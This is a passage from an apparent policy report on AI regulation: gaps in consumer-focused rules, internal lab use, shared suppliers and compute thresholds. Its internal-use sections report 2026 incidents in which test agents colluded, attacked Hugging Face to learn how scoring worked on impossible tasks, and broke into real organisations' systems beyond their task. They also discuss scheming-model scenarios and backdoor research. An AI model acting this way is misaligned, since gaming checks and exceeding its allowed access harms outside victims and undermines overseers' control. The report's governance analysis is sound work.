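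The reply is strongest for aviation, where the FAA must approve an airliner's design, including its critical software, before the plane carries passengers. It is weakest for hiring, where applicants have to find the problem and sue. The EU's AI Act fills some of these gaps by classifying hiring software and certain safety components of infrastructure as high-risk.

Lawmakers have a good reason to leave a system out of a general AI law when another regulator can inspect it before it causes harm, since including it would duplicate rules. That reason doesn't apply to systems that nobody checks. An exemption for everything that doesn't face consumers would cover both an approved airliner and a hiring tool that nobody has examined.

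## AI used inside the laboratories before release

An exemption for AI that doesn't face consumers would also cover the models that developers run on their own computers. The release premise, that a model can't hurt the public if the public can't use it, clearly holds for some harms. For example, a teenager can't confide in a chatbot that its developer hasn't released. But a model can also affect people who have no access to it. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models under test had got into the computer systems of outside organisations.

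### How internal use differs from a public product

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count a system as in internal use, rather than in development, once it starts doing real work for the company that built it. Such a system differs from a public product in several ways relevant to how dangerous it is.

The models used inside laboratories are newer than those available to the public, because developers use them first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Mythos Preview, which Anthropic later gave only to selected organisations, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, gives that figure in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien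 and colleagues), which describes weeks or months of internal use as normal for the most advanced models. Companies publish few such dates, and they may never release some models.

Internal models often have fewer safeguards. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to block misuse. For research, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

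AI systems used inside a laboratory can also have access to its servers that a customer's chatbot lacks. According to Kwon and Casper, a company may let an internal system read its private code, write new code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees may be able to change the system's basic instructions, so a careless or malicious employee could turn it to harmful ends.

Finally, outsiders see very little of how laboratories use AI internally. Users complain about a public product, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals study it, but internal use produces none of these signals. Outside audits don't fill the gap, because they largely leave out the risks of internal use before release, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). An internal system may also change from day to day, while a public product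 usually changes in distinct versions that someone can test.

Much internal use is harmless. A small model that summarizes meetings or sorts email is no more dangerous in a laboratory than in an insurance office. The concern is with the most capable models, particularly when they have wide access.

### Three arguments against the release premise

The basic objection is that some dangers of AI don't depend on customers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, identified three of them in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). The paper compares AI with cars and toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the main risk is to the buyer. Testing before release suits AI too if most of the danger comes from customers.

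The first danger is theft. A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company can stop customers from misusing a product by withdrawing it, but thieves can target the weights for as long as they exist. The second danger is misuse by the company's own employees. The third is an agent that pursues a goal nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR argued that developers should test models before using them widely in-house, as well as before release.

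Three months later, Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which describes two scenarios that might follow when developers use AI to do AI research. In one, a company hands research to a model that is "scheming", meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. The work gives the model access to computing power and a role in training its successors, so it could entrench those goals before anyone noticed. In the other, the model works as intended, but research speeds up so much that the company gains economic and political power without the public or the government knowing.

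Nobody has shown that either scenario has happened. Both depend on AI doing a large share of the research, and that condition has come closer to being met since 2025. Kwon and Casper cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Writing code puts a model's work into the systems that train the next one, though it is a different task from deciding what to research.

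Kwon and Casper mainly argue that internal use is "upstream" of public products. What a company does with its best internal models affects which products it releases and how soon. If an internal model also helps choose training data or write tests for its successor, a flaw in that work could end up in a chatbot that millions of people use. So even someone who cares only about consumers has a reason to care about internal use. The mechanism is clear enough, but outsiders cannot measure how large the effect is.

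Regulation in other industries starts before a product is sold. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must take precautions even if they never sell anything, and Stix and colleagues found comparable rules for new chemicals and pesticides.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

These dangers became at least partly real in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a practice target. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that the company described as highly persistent. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

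METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. It also reports that about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that their main aim in attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Some agents took part even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

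The agents also did things together that none could have done alone, so a developer that tested each agent separately might have missed the danger.

METR's account is the best independent evidence available, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and acknowledged that this analysis was often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the account, but METR reported that the text identifies every removal important to the conclusions.

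OpenAI's own staff launched the agents in the test, and the public was not offered the agents and did not see their output. The immediate victim, Hugging Face, had no role in the test, and the incident also affected its customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Among the seven test cases, the unreleased model was marked "possibly" in the column for harm to the public. The Hugging Face incident shows that harm can spread beyond the laboratory.

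### Incidents at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

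Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. But they did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs some of Anthropic's tests. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later.

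The three models behaved differently when they encountered evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Claude Mythos 5 at first recognised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic found this mildly encouraging but cautioned that three cases are not a controlled comparison.

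Anthropic regards the incidents mainly as failures in how people set up the tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, its models did not exploit an unknown software flaw to get online, a difference that Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also notes. This reflects better on the models but does little to support the release premise, which depends on laboratories containing the models they test.

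Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked this behaviour. If so, these models were more dangerous to outsiders during internal tests than in the form the public could use, which is the opposite of what the release premise implies.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. All six involved environments run by the same partner, so this isn't a general failure rate. But even a low rate is concerning when a company runs so many tests and each one instructs a capable model to hack something.

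The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". In September a third company, Google, reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

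The true number of incidents could be higher, because neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. They might never have known about it without the company's search. Only a few companies train frontier models, and three of them had such incidents within months. But these incidents all happened during hacking tests, so they are weak evidence of how often other internal uses go wrong.

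### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

Two exemptions in the AI Act could cover internal models. Article 2(8), the exemption for research and testing described earlier, ends once a system or model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".

The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a company therefore puts a system into service when it lets its own staff in the EU use it, so the Article 2(8) exemption no longer applies. Pistillo also reads Article 2(6) narrowly, because scientific research is unlikely to be a general-purpose model's only purpose and the Act's explanatory text treats research aimed at products separately. On this reading, a small model that researchers build to study deception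 would be exempt, but a model that speeds up work on the next commercial product would not.

There are three difficulties with this argument:

- For general-purpose models, the Act's main provision on scope mentions only placing them on the market, not putting them into service. Pistillo answers with Recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But recitals explain a law and can't override it.
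- Most frontier developers are American. If only staff in San Francisco use a model, a regulator would need another link to Europe, such as use of the model's output there.
- Scientific and commercial research overlap. A new training method may begin as pure science and end up in a product. Pistillo looks for help in EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research partly by its small scale, but concedes that the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale.

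The summer's incidents are even harder to bring under the Act because they happened during testing, which Article 2(8) expressly excludes. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that exception refers to planned trials and fits an accident poorly.

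The official's position would let the Commission act over Hugging Face, but only after a model had got out. The Commission also made a broader argument to Soares, that providers of advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. That duty can plausibly cover how a company tested a model that is now on the market, but it isn't clear that the duty ever begins for a model that never goes on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, attributes the problem to the Act's design as product law, built around the moment when something enters the market.

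The Commission may soon test these arguments. Its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. As of December 6, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

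It is also uncertain whether incidents will be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future ones. Soares writes that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on the May RubyGems incident.

### California and New York name internal use directly

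California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, leave less room for argument. Both regulate large frontier developers, and both mention internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, whose analysis dates from January 2026, the two laws require these companies to:

- publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight
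- review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally"
- send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter
- report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

This directly rejects the release premise, but neither law defines "extensively". Suppose ten researchers each direct a thousand agents for a weekend, while 2,000 other employees use the same model for a month to edit their writing. The second use involves more people and more time, but the first is probably more dangerous. A company could argue that either use falls short of "extensive". Until a regulator or court defines the word, each company has to decide for itself when the review is due.

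Regulators will also find the companies' statements hard to check, because they receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to verify those summaries. Companies also set their own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures, so a system could change a great deal through many small steps without triggering one. New York requires developers to register, so the state knows whom to ask, but registration doesn't show which models they are running. California has no register but protects employees who report dangers.

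The laws also leave a gap because they focus on catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A break-in at a software company may fall well short of that threshold.

General law can still apply. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal non-profit had already sued under the state's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls that case completely without merit. Neither case depends on treating the victim as a consumer.

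### The case for lighter duties

Developers have good reasons to want lighter rules for internal use. They know who their employees are, can log what they do and can dismiss anyone who misuses a model, so deliberate misuse is probably much rarer than on a public service. That justifies giving staff some freedoms that the public doesn't have. But these controls on employees offer less protection against agents. In the summer's incidents, no employee is known to have set out to harm anyone, and the intrusions happened during tests that the companies had arranged.

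Anthropic points out that a model undergoes safety testing before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". It removes some safeguards during tests to measure the model's underlying ability, which matters because a thief or a clever user might remove them too. If rules made such tests too difficult, companies might release models they understood less well. But this is a reason to contain tests properly rather than exempt them from the rules. Anthropic's own list of measures that might have prevented its incidents includes checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they run.

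A broad rule could also slow safety research. Researchers sometimes train a small model to have a hidden fault, such as a secret trigger for bad behaviour, and then test whether standard safety training removes it. Requiring a full risk report for every such experiment would take up researchers' time and protect almost nobody. Maheshwari and colleagues would generally limit reports to the most capable or riskiest internal model, with a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable one. That would exempt most experiments but still cover the models that worry METR and Stix and colleagues.

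Penalties might also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and a company that expects a fine for whatever it finds may search less thoroughly. Similarly, METR's investigators at OpenAI wrote that they had considered whether their report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Regulators could reduce the disincentive to search by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

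### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have begun to let outsiders watch more closely. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

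These arrangements address what Kwon and Casper consider the most basic problem, that regulators can't ask about systems they don't know exist. An evaluator who works in the building can see ordinary operations as well as accidents, and may notice an open connection in a test environment before a model finds it. Evaluators can also compare what a company reports with what its staff do, which isn't possible from a quarterly summary.

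Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but bank examiners have legal powers that don't depend on the bank's consent. METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement and can't order it to stop a test.

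## Many organisations relying on a few suppliers

A fault that a developer misses before release reaches every organisation that uses the model. This counts against the independence premise, that business deployments fail separately. The premise fits the start-up whose coding agent wiped its database, but it fits much less well in the last of the seven test cases, where hundreds of hospitals rely on one model.

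Organisations can share a dependency in three ways. They may use the same model, which makes the same mistakes for all of them. They may use the same service, which can stop for all of them at once. Or their programs may contain the same software component, which an attacker can use to get into all of them.

People notice an outage within minutes, but a shared mistake can go on for months because the model keeps working and each hospital sees only a few odd results. Hundreds of American hospitals had the sepsis warning tool described earlier when researchers at one university published its poor results. A compromised component is also hard to spot, and by the time someone finds the malicious code, attackers may have copied passwords from every organisation that installed the component.

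### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its AI system in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* hospitals lose their systems is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* hospitals from 100. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 to 100 gives the chance that ten or more hospitals lose their systems in one year, which is about 0.000000076, or 1 in 13 million.

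Now suppose all 100 hospitals rely on one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that every hospital fails is then 1 in 100. Having ten suppliers, each serving ten hospitals, falls between the two cases.

| | 100 separate systems | Ten suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no hospital fails | 37% | 90% | 99% |
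| Chance that ten or more fail | 1 in 13 million | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

The expected number of failures is the same under each arrangement, so a regulator who looks only at the average will see no difference. Experience can mislead even more. When hospitals use separate systems, at least one fails in almost two years out of three, but when they all share one supplier, there is an 82% chance that none fails for 20 years, which would make the riskier arrangement look safer.

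Whether it matters that failures happen at the same time depends on spare capacity. A hospital that loses its system can send patients to its neighbours, unless they have lost theirs too. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that fail in a year, so that ten failures are 100 times as bad as one. Expected harm is then about 2 units a year with separate systems, 11 with ten suppliers and 100 with one. The square is only an illustration. If the model drafts letters that staff can easily write themselves, harm may grow no faster than the number of hospitals that fail.

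Real hospitals share suppliers but have their own settings, staff and backups, so they are neither completely independent nor completely tied together. The market for the underlying cloud services is fairly concentrated. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon received 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Spending is a rough guide to dependence, because an emergency department may rely on a smaller contract than a video game does.

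### Different models, similar mistakes

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster. In its model, firms hiring from the same pool rank candidates with either a shared algorithm or their own evaluators. The algorithm is more accurate than any single evaluator, so each firm has reason to choose it. But a second firm that uses the same ranking adds no new information, whereas an independent evaluator might have spotted a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated. The firms can therefore hire worse candidates overall than if each had used its own evaluator.

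However, a later theoretical paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), puts an upper limit on how much a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". But overall welfare is a total, so it can stay high even if every employer rejects the same few people.

The theory is about firms that share one algorithm. Most of the problem would disappear if firms bought different models that made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models do make different mistakes. They used two existing data sets of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If models picked their wrong answers at random, both would choose the same one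 a third of the time in the first data set, where every question had three wrong options, and less often in the second, where most questions had more.

| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, as measured | 60% | 42% |

Models shared more of their errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. A customer who switched from one to the other for safety would have gained almost nothing.

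Suppose a hospital asks two models the same four-option question and calls a doctor when they disagree. This check is worth having, but it is weaker than it looks. Of every 100 questions both models get wrong, it would expose 67 if their errors were random, but only 40 at the rate of agreement Kim and colleagues measured.

The study has limits. It measured how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often both are wrong at once. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so careful people might choose the same ones too, and when the official answer is mistaken, good models will appear to share an error. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from reading a patient's notes. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may differ. Still, if models' errors become more alike as accuracy improves, better models are unlikely to solve the problem.

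Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models' scores of real résumés and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20%. When all of them used the same model for the same job, it was 75%, because they all interviewed the same people. Using different models left far fewer applicants without an interview, but still many more than if the employers' decisions had been independent. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

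Other results from the simulation support monoculture. When all employers used one model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because those the model favoured had several offers to choose from. Employers did best with the newest models, which made similar mistakes but fewer of them. Choosing a worse model for the sake of variety can therefore do more harm than good.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers, may make models' biases more alike, particularly on age. An auditor who tests one hiring model might find only a slight preference for younger applicants. If the other widely used models share that preference, an older applicant faces it at every employer that uses one of them, and auditing the models one at a time will not reveal this.

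### When a supplier stops

On October 20, 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Software could no longer find the database, and other Amazon services that depended on it failed. Messaging apps, games and the AI search engine Perplexity went down, as did online services at Lloyds Bank in Britain. Amazon took about 15 hours to restore normal operation. The affected customers were unrelated, and many probably did not know they relied on a database in Virginia.

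A service can also stop for legal reasons. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on export controls, the rules on which technologies companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening.

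The order gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added new safeguards. In a notice quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it would begin restoring access the next day. Customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait slightly longer, so buying the same model from two cloud companies would not have protected them from losing access.

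Little is known about how the withdrawal affected customers. Anthropic apologised for the disruption and said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but gave no figures for businesses that had to stop work. The harm was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days and companies could go back to whichever of Anthropic's other models they had used the week before. The same order would do far more harm if hospitals had been using the model in their daily work for a year.

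The law firm Greenberg Traurig also noted, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that companies now had to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of the people using their AI. Few customers can have planned for that when they chose a model, and their engineers, however skilled, could not have kept the service running.

### A compromised component

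LiteLLM is a free package of code that lets a program use many AI models through one interface. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* reports that on March 24, 2026 a group called TeamPCP published two altered versions on the site where programmers normally download it. The altered code ran automatically and copied credentials, including keys to cloud accounts. It also installed a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to return.

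Schaumann (2026), in a notice to a security mailing list titled *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, reports that the attackers had apparently got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws. An organisation could thus lose its passwords because of an attack on a program it had never installed.

LiteLLM is downloaded about 97 million times a month, but it has fewer users than that because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The attack exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated sequences that build and test programs, according to OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026). An AI system wrote that summary, so the totals are less certain than the attack itself. The totals also measure exposure rather than loss, and an organisation that replaced its keys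 in time may have suffered no harm beyond the extra work.

The agents discussed earlier make this kind of theft more dangerous. If a company gives an agent keys to its live database, anyone who copies those keys can do whatever the agent could do, without tricking the model.

### How financial authorities look for shared suppliers

Banking regulators have worried about connected failures for much longer than AI regulators have, because one bank's collapse can bring down others. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities but can't give them binding orders. In early 2025 it asked its members how they monitored AI. It received 28 answers from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation.

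The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) concludes that authorities' monitoring is "still at an early stage". Many authorities asked financial firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical that AI was. Few collected data on whether AI was leading firms to make the same market decisions. Their definitions of AI also differed, which makes their figures hard to compare. More reassuringly, financial firms seemed to be making little use of generative AI for critical functions so far.

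The FSB proposes indicators of how critical a supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a customer could find a substitute. Its case study divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers, which A-Team Insight lists as hardware, cloud computing, training data, trained models and applications. A bank that buys applications from five companies could still depend on a single supplier, because all five applications could run on one model, or on different models in one company's data centres.

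In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. Two of them cover risks from cyberattacks, technology and outside suppliers. FSB (2026) says the practices are not meant as an international standard, but the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use them as a yardstick. In an August letter, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked financial firms to make sure their critical suppliers are resilient, according to Compliance Alliance's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026).

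November 2026 research by the European Central Bank counts directly against the independence premise. It found that financial firms can face the same risks from AI even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. If a bank uses a model to score loans and a fund uses the same model to research shares, both are affected when it stops working.

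The EU has gone beyond monitoring by letting the three European financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. This power comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains how the authorities chose the suppliers. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the authorities used these registers to assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily its customers could replace it. They then gave suppliers that looked critical a chance to respond.

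The authorities designated 19 companies in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the criteria for designation depends on whether a supplier deals with consumers. The criteria come close to measuring how much firms depend on the same suppliers, and they work because the law makes thousands of firms report which suppliers they rely on. No similar register covers hospitals' AI suppliers across the EU.

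Evidence supports this attention to suppliers. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). Most failures therefore began elsewhere, so overseeing suppliers can't replace good management inside a bank.

Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. The overseers can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect it and make recommendations to it, and the supplier may face financial penalties in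 some circumstances. Banks remain responsible for managing their own risks.

### Is one strong supplier safer than many weak ones?

A supporter of the independence premise could concede that organisations share dependencies but argue that this is no cause for concern. A hundred hospitals can't each hire a first-rate security team, but one large supplier can. If it cuts each hospital's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of hospital failures falls from one a year to one every ten years. When the total harm is just the sum of the harm at each hospital, that reduction is enough to make the shared supplier the safer choice.

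A supplier's greater reliability doesn't necessarily make sharing it safer when harms get worse by coinciding. Even if the supplier has only a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that all 100 hospitals fail together is about 13,000 times the chance that ten or more fail independently. If harm grows as the square of the number of failures, the supplier would have to be about 50 times as reliable as an individual hospital for sharing it to be safer. Some suppliers may well be that reliable, but size doesn't guarantee it. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for the authorities to act on "poor patching by big tech", meaning slow or faulty repair of known security flaws. A large supplier is also a more rewarding target for an attacker.

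Supervision is a stronger part of the reply, because one inspection of a shared model could protect every hospital that uses it, while a regulator could never examine each hospital's own software. But the regulator needs the power to inspect. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* describes doubts about how much power EU regulators have over American technology companies, even though the list includes some European subsidiaries. The June withdrawal gives those doubts more weight, because an order from Washington would have made Anthropic's models unavailable even if a European supervisor had inspected the company every month and found nothing wrong.

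The last part of the reply is that customers can switch. In June they could, and those who had already tested a second model presumably had less trouble that weekend. Switching works well when one model disappears and its rivals keep running, but less well when the rivals depend on the same supplier. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours. Cloudflare is not on the DORA list, which the EU published that same day. LiteLLM, a tool designed to make switching between models easy, is an even clearer example, because thousands of organisations came to depend on it.

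Switching suppliers helps least with mistakes that their models share. Organisations have no reason to switch away from a model that appears to be working, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the replacement would often make the same mistake. A hospital has a better chance of finding such mistakes if its doctors regularly judge a sample of cases before they see the model's answer. Doctors have blind spots too, but these are less likely to come from the same training data.

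## Measures based on the model or its developer

A rule about consumer products doesn't cover the water plant, the laboratory or the hospitals' shared supplier, so a regulator concerned about them needs a different measure. Bommasani and colleagues sort the thresholds that lawmakers could use for AI into four groups, each with a precedent in older law.

| Family | What the rule measures | Precedent |
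|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company, for example its staff or revenue | American employers with ten or fewer employees need not keep some records of workplace injuries |
| Cost | What went into building the model, for example computing power | American factories need a permit if they can emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants a year |
| Model | What the finished model can do, for example how well it finds software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
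| Impact | How many people use the model, and for what | The EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

They advise starting with the measure that matches the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. A law meant to stop people misusing a dangerous ability should depend on tests of that ability, and one meant to prevent widespread disruption should depend on how people use the model. Practical concerns, including the three tests on which facing consumers did well, come second.

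Current laws on the most advanced models only partly follow this advice. They are meant mostly to prevent catastrophes, which would call for testing what a model can do, but they rely largely on computing power and company size.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

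training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For example, DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though it can argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the state threshold.

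A developer chooses *N* and *D* before training starts, so it knows early which laws will apply. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as the main reason that laws use training compute. Training compute is also a rough forecast of what the model will be able to do. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could make such forecasts using "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, and that they could focus on the large companies best able to bear the burden.

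The forecast goes out of date quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations to train. Another developer could reproduce it with a tenth of the computation after about 25 months at the slowest of these rates, or in less than seven months at the fastest.

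A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but then it also covers more models that are harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that setting the threshold below the level of the leading models is the most cautious choice, but warns that this may create unnecessary burdens.

Developers can also start from someone else's model. In distillation, they train a new model on the outputs of a more capable one, which takes much less computation than building the same ability from scratch. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California's law counts a developer's later training towards the total, but such a small addition rarely takes a model over the threshold.

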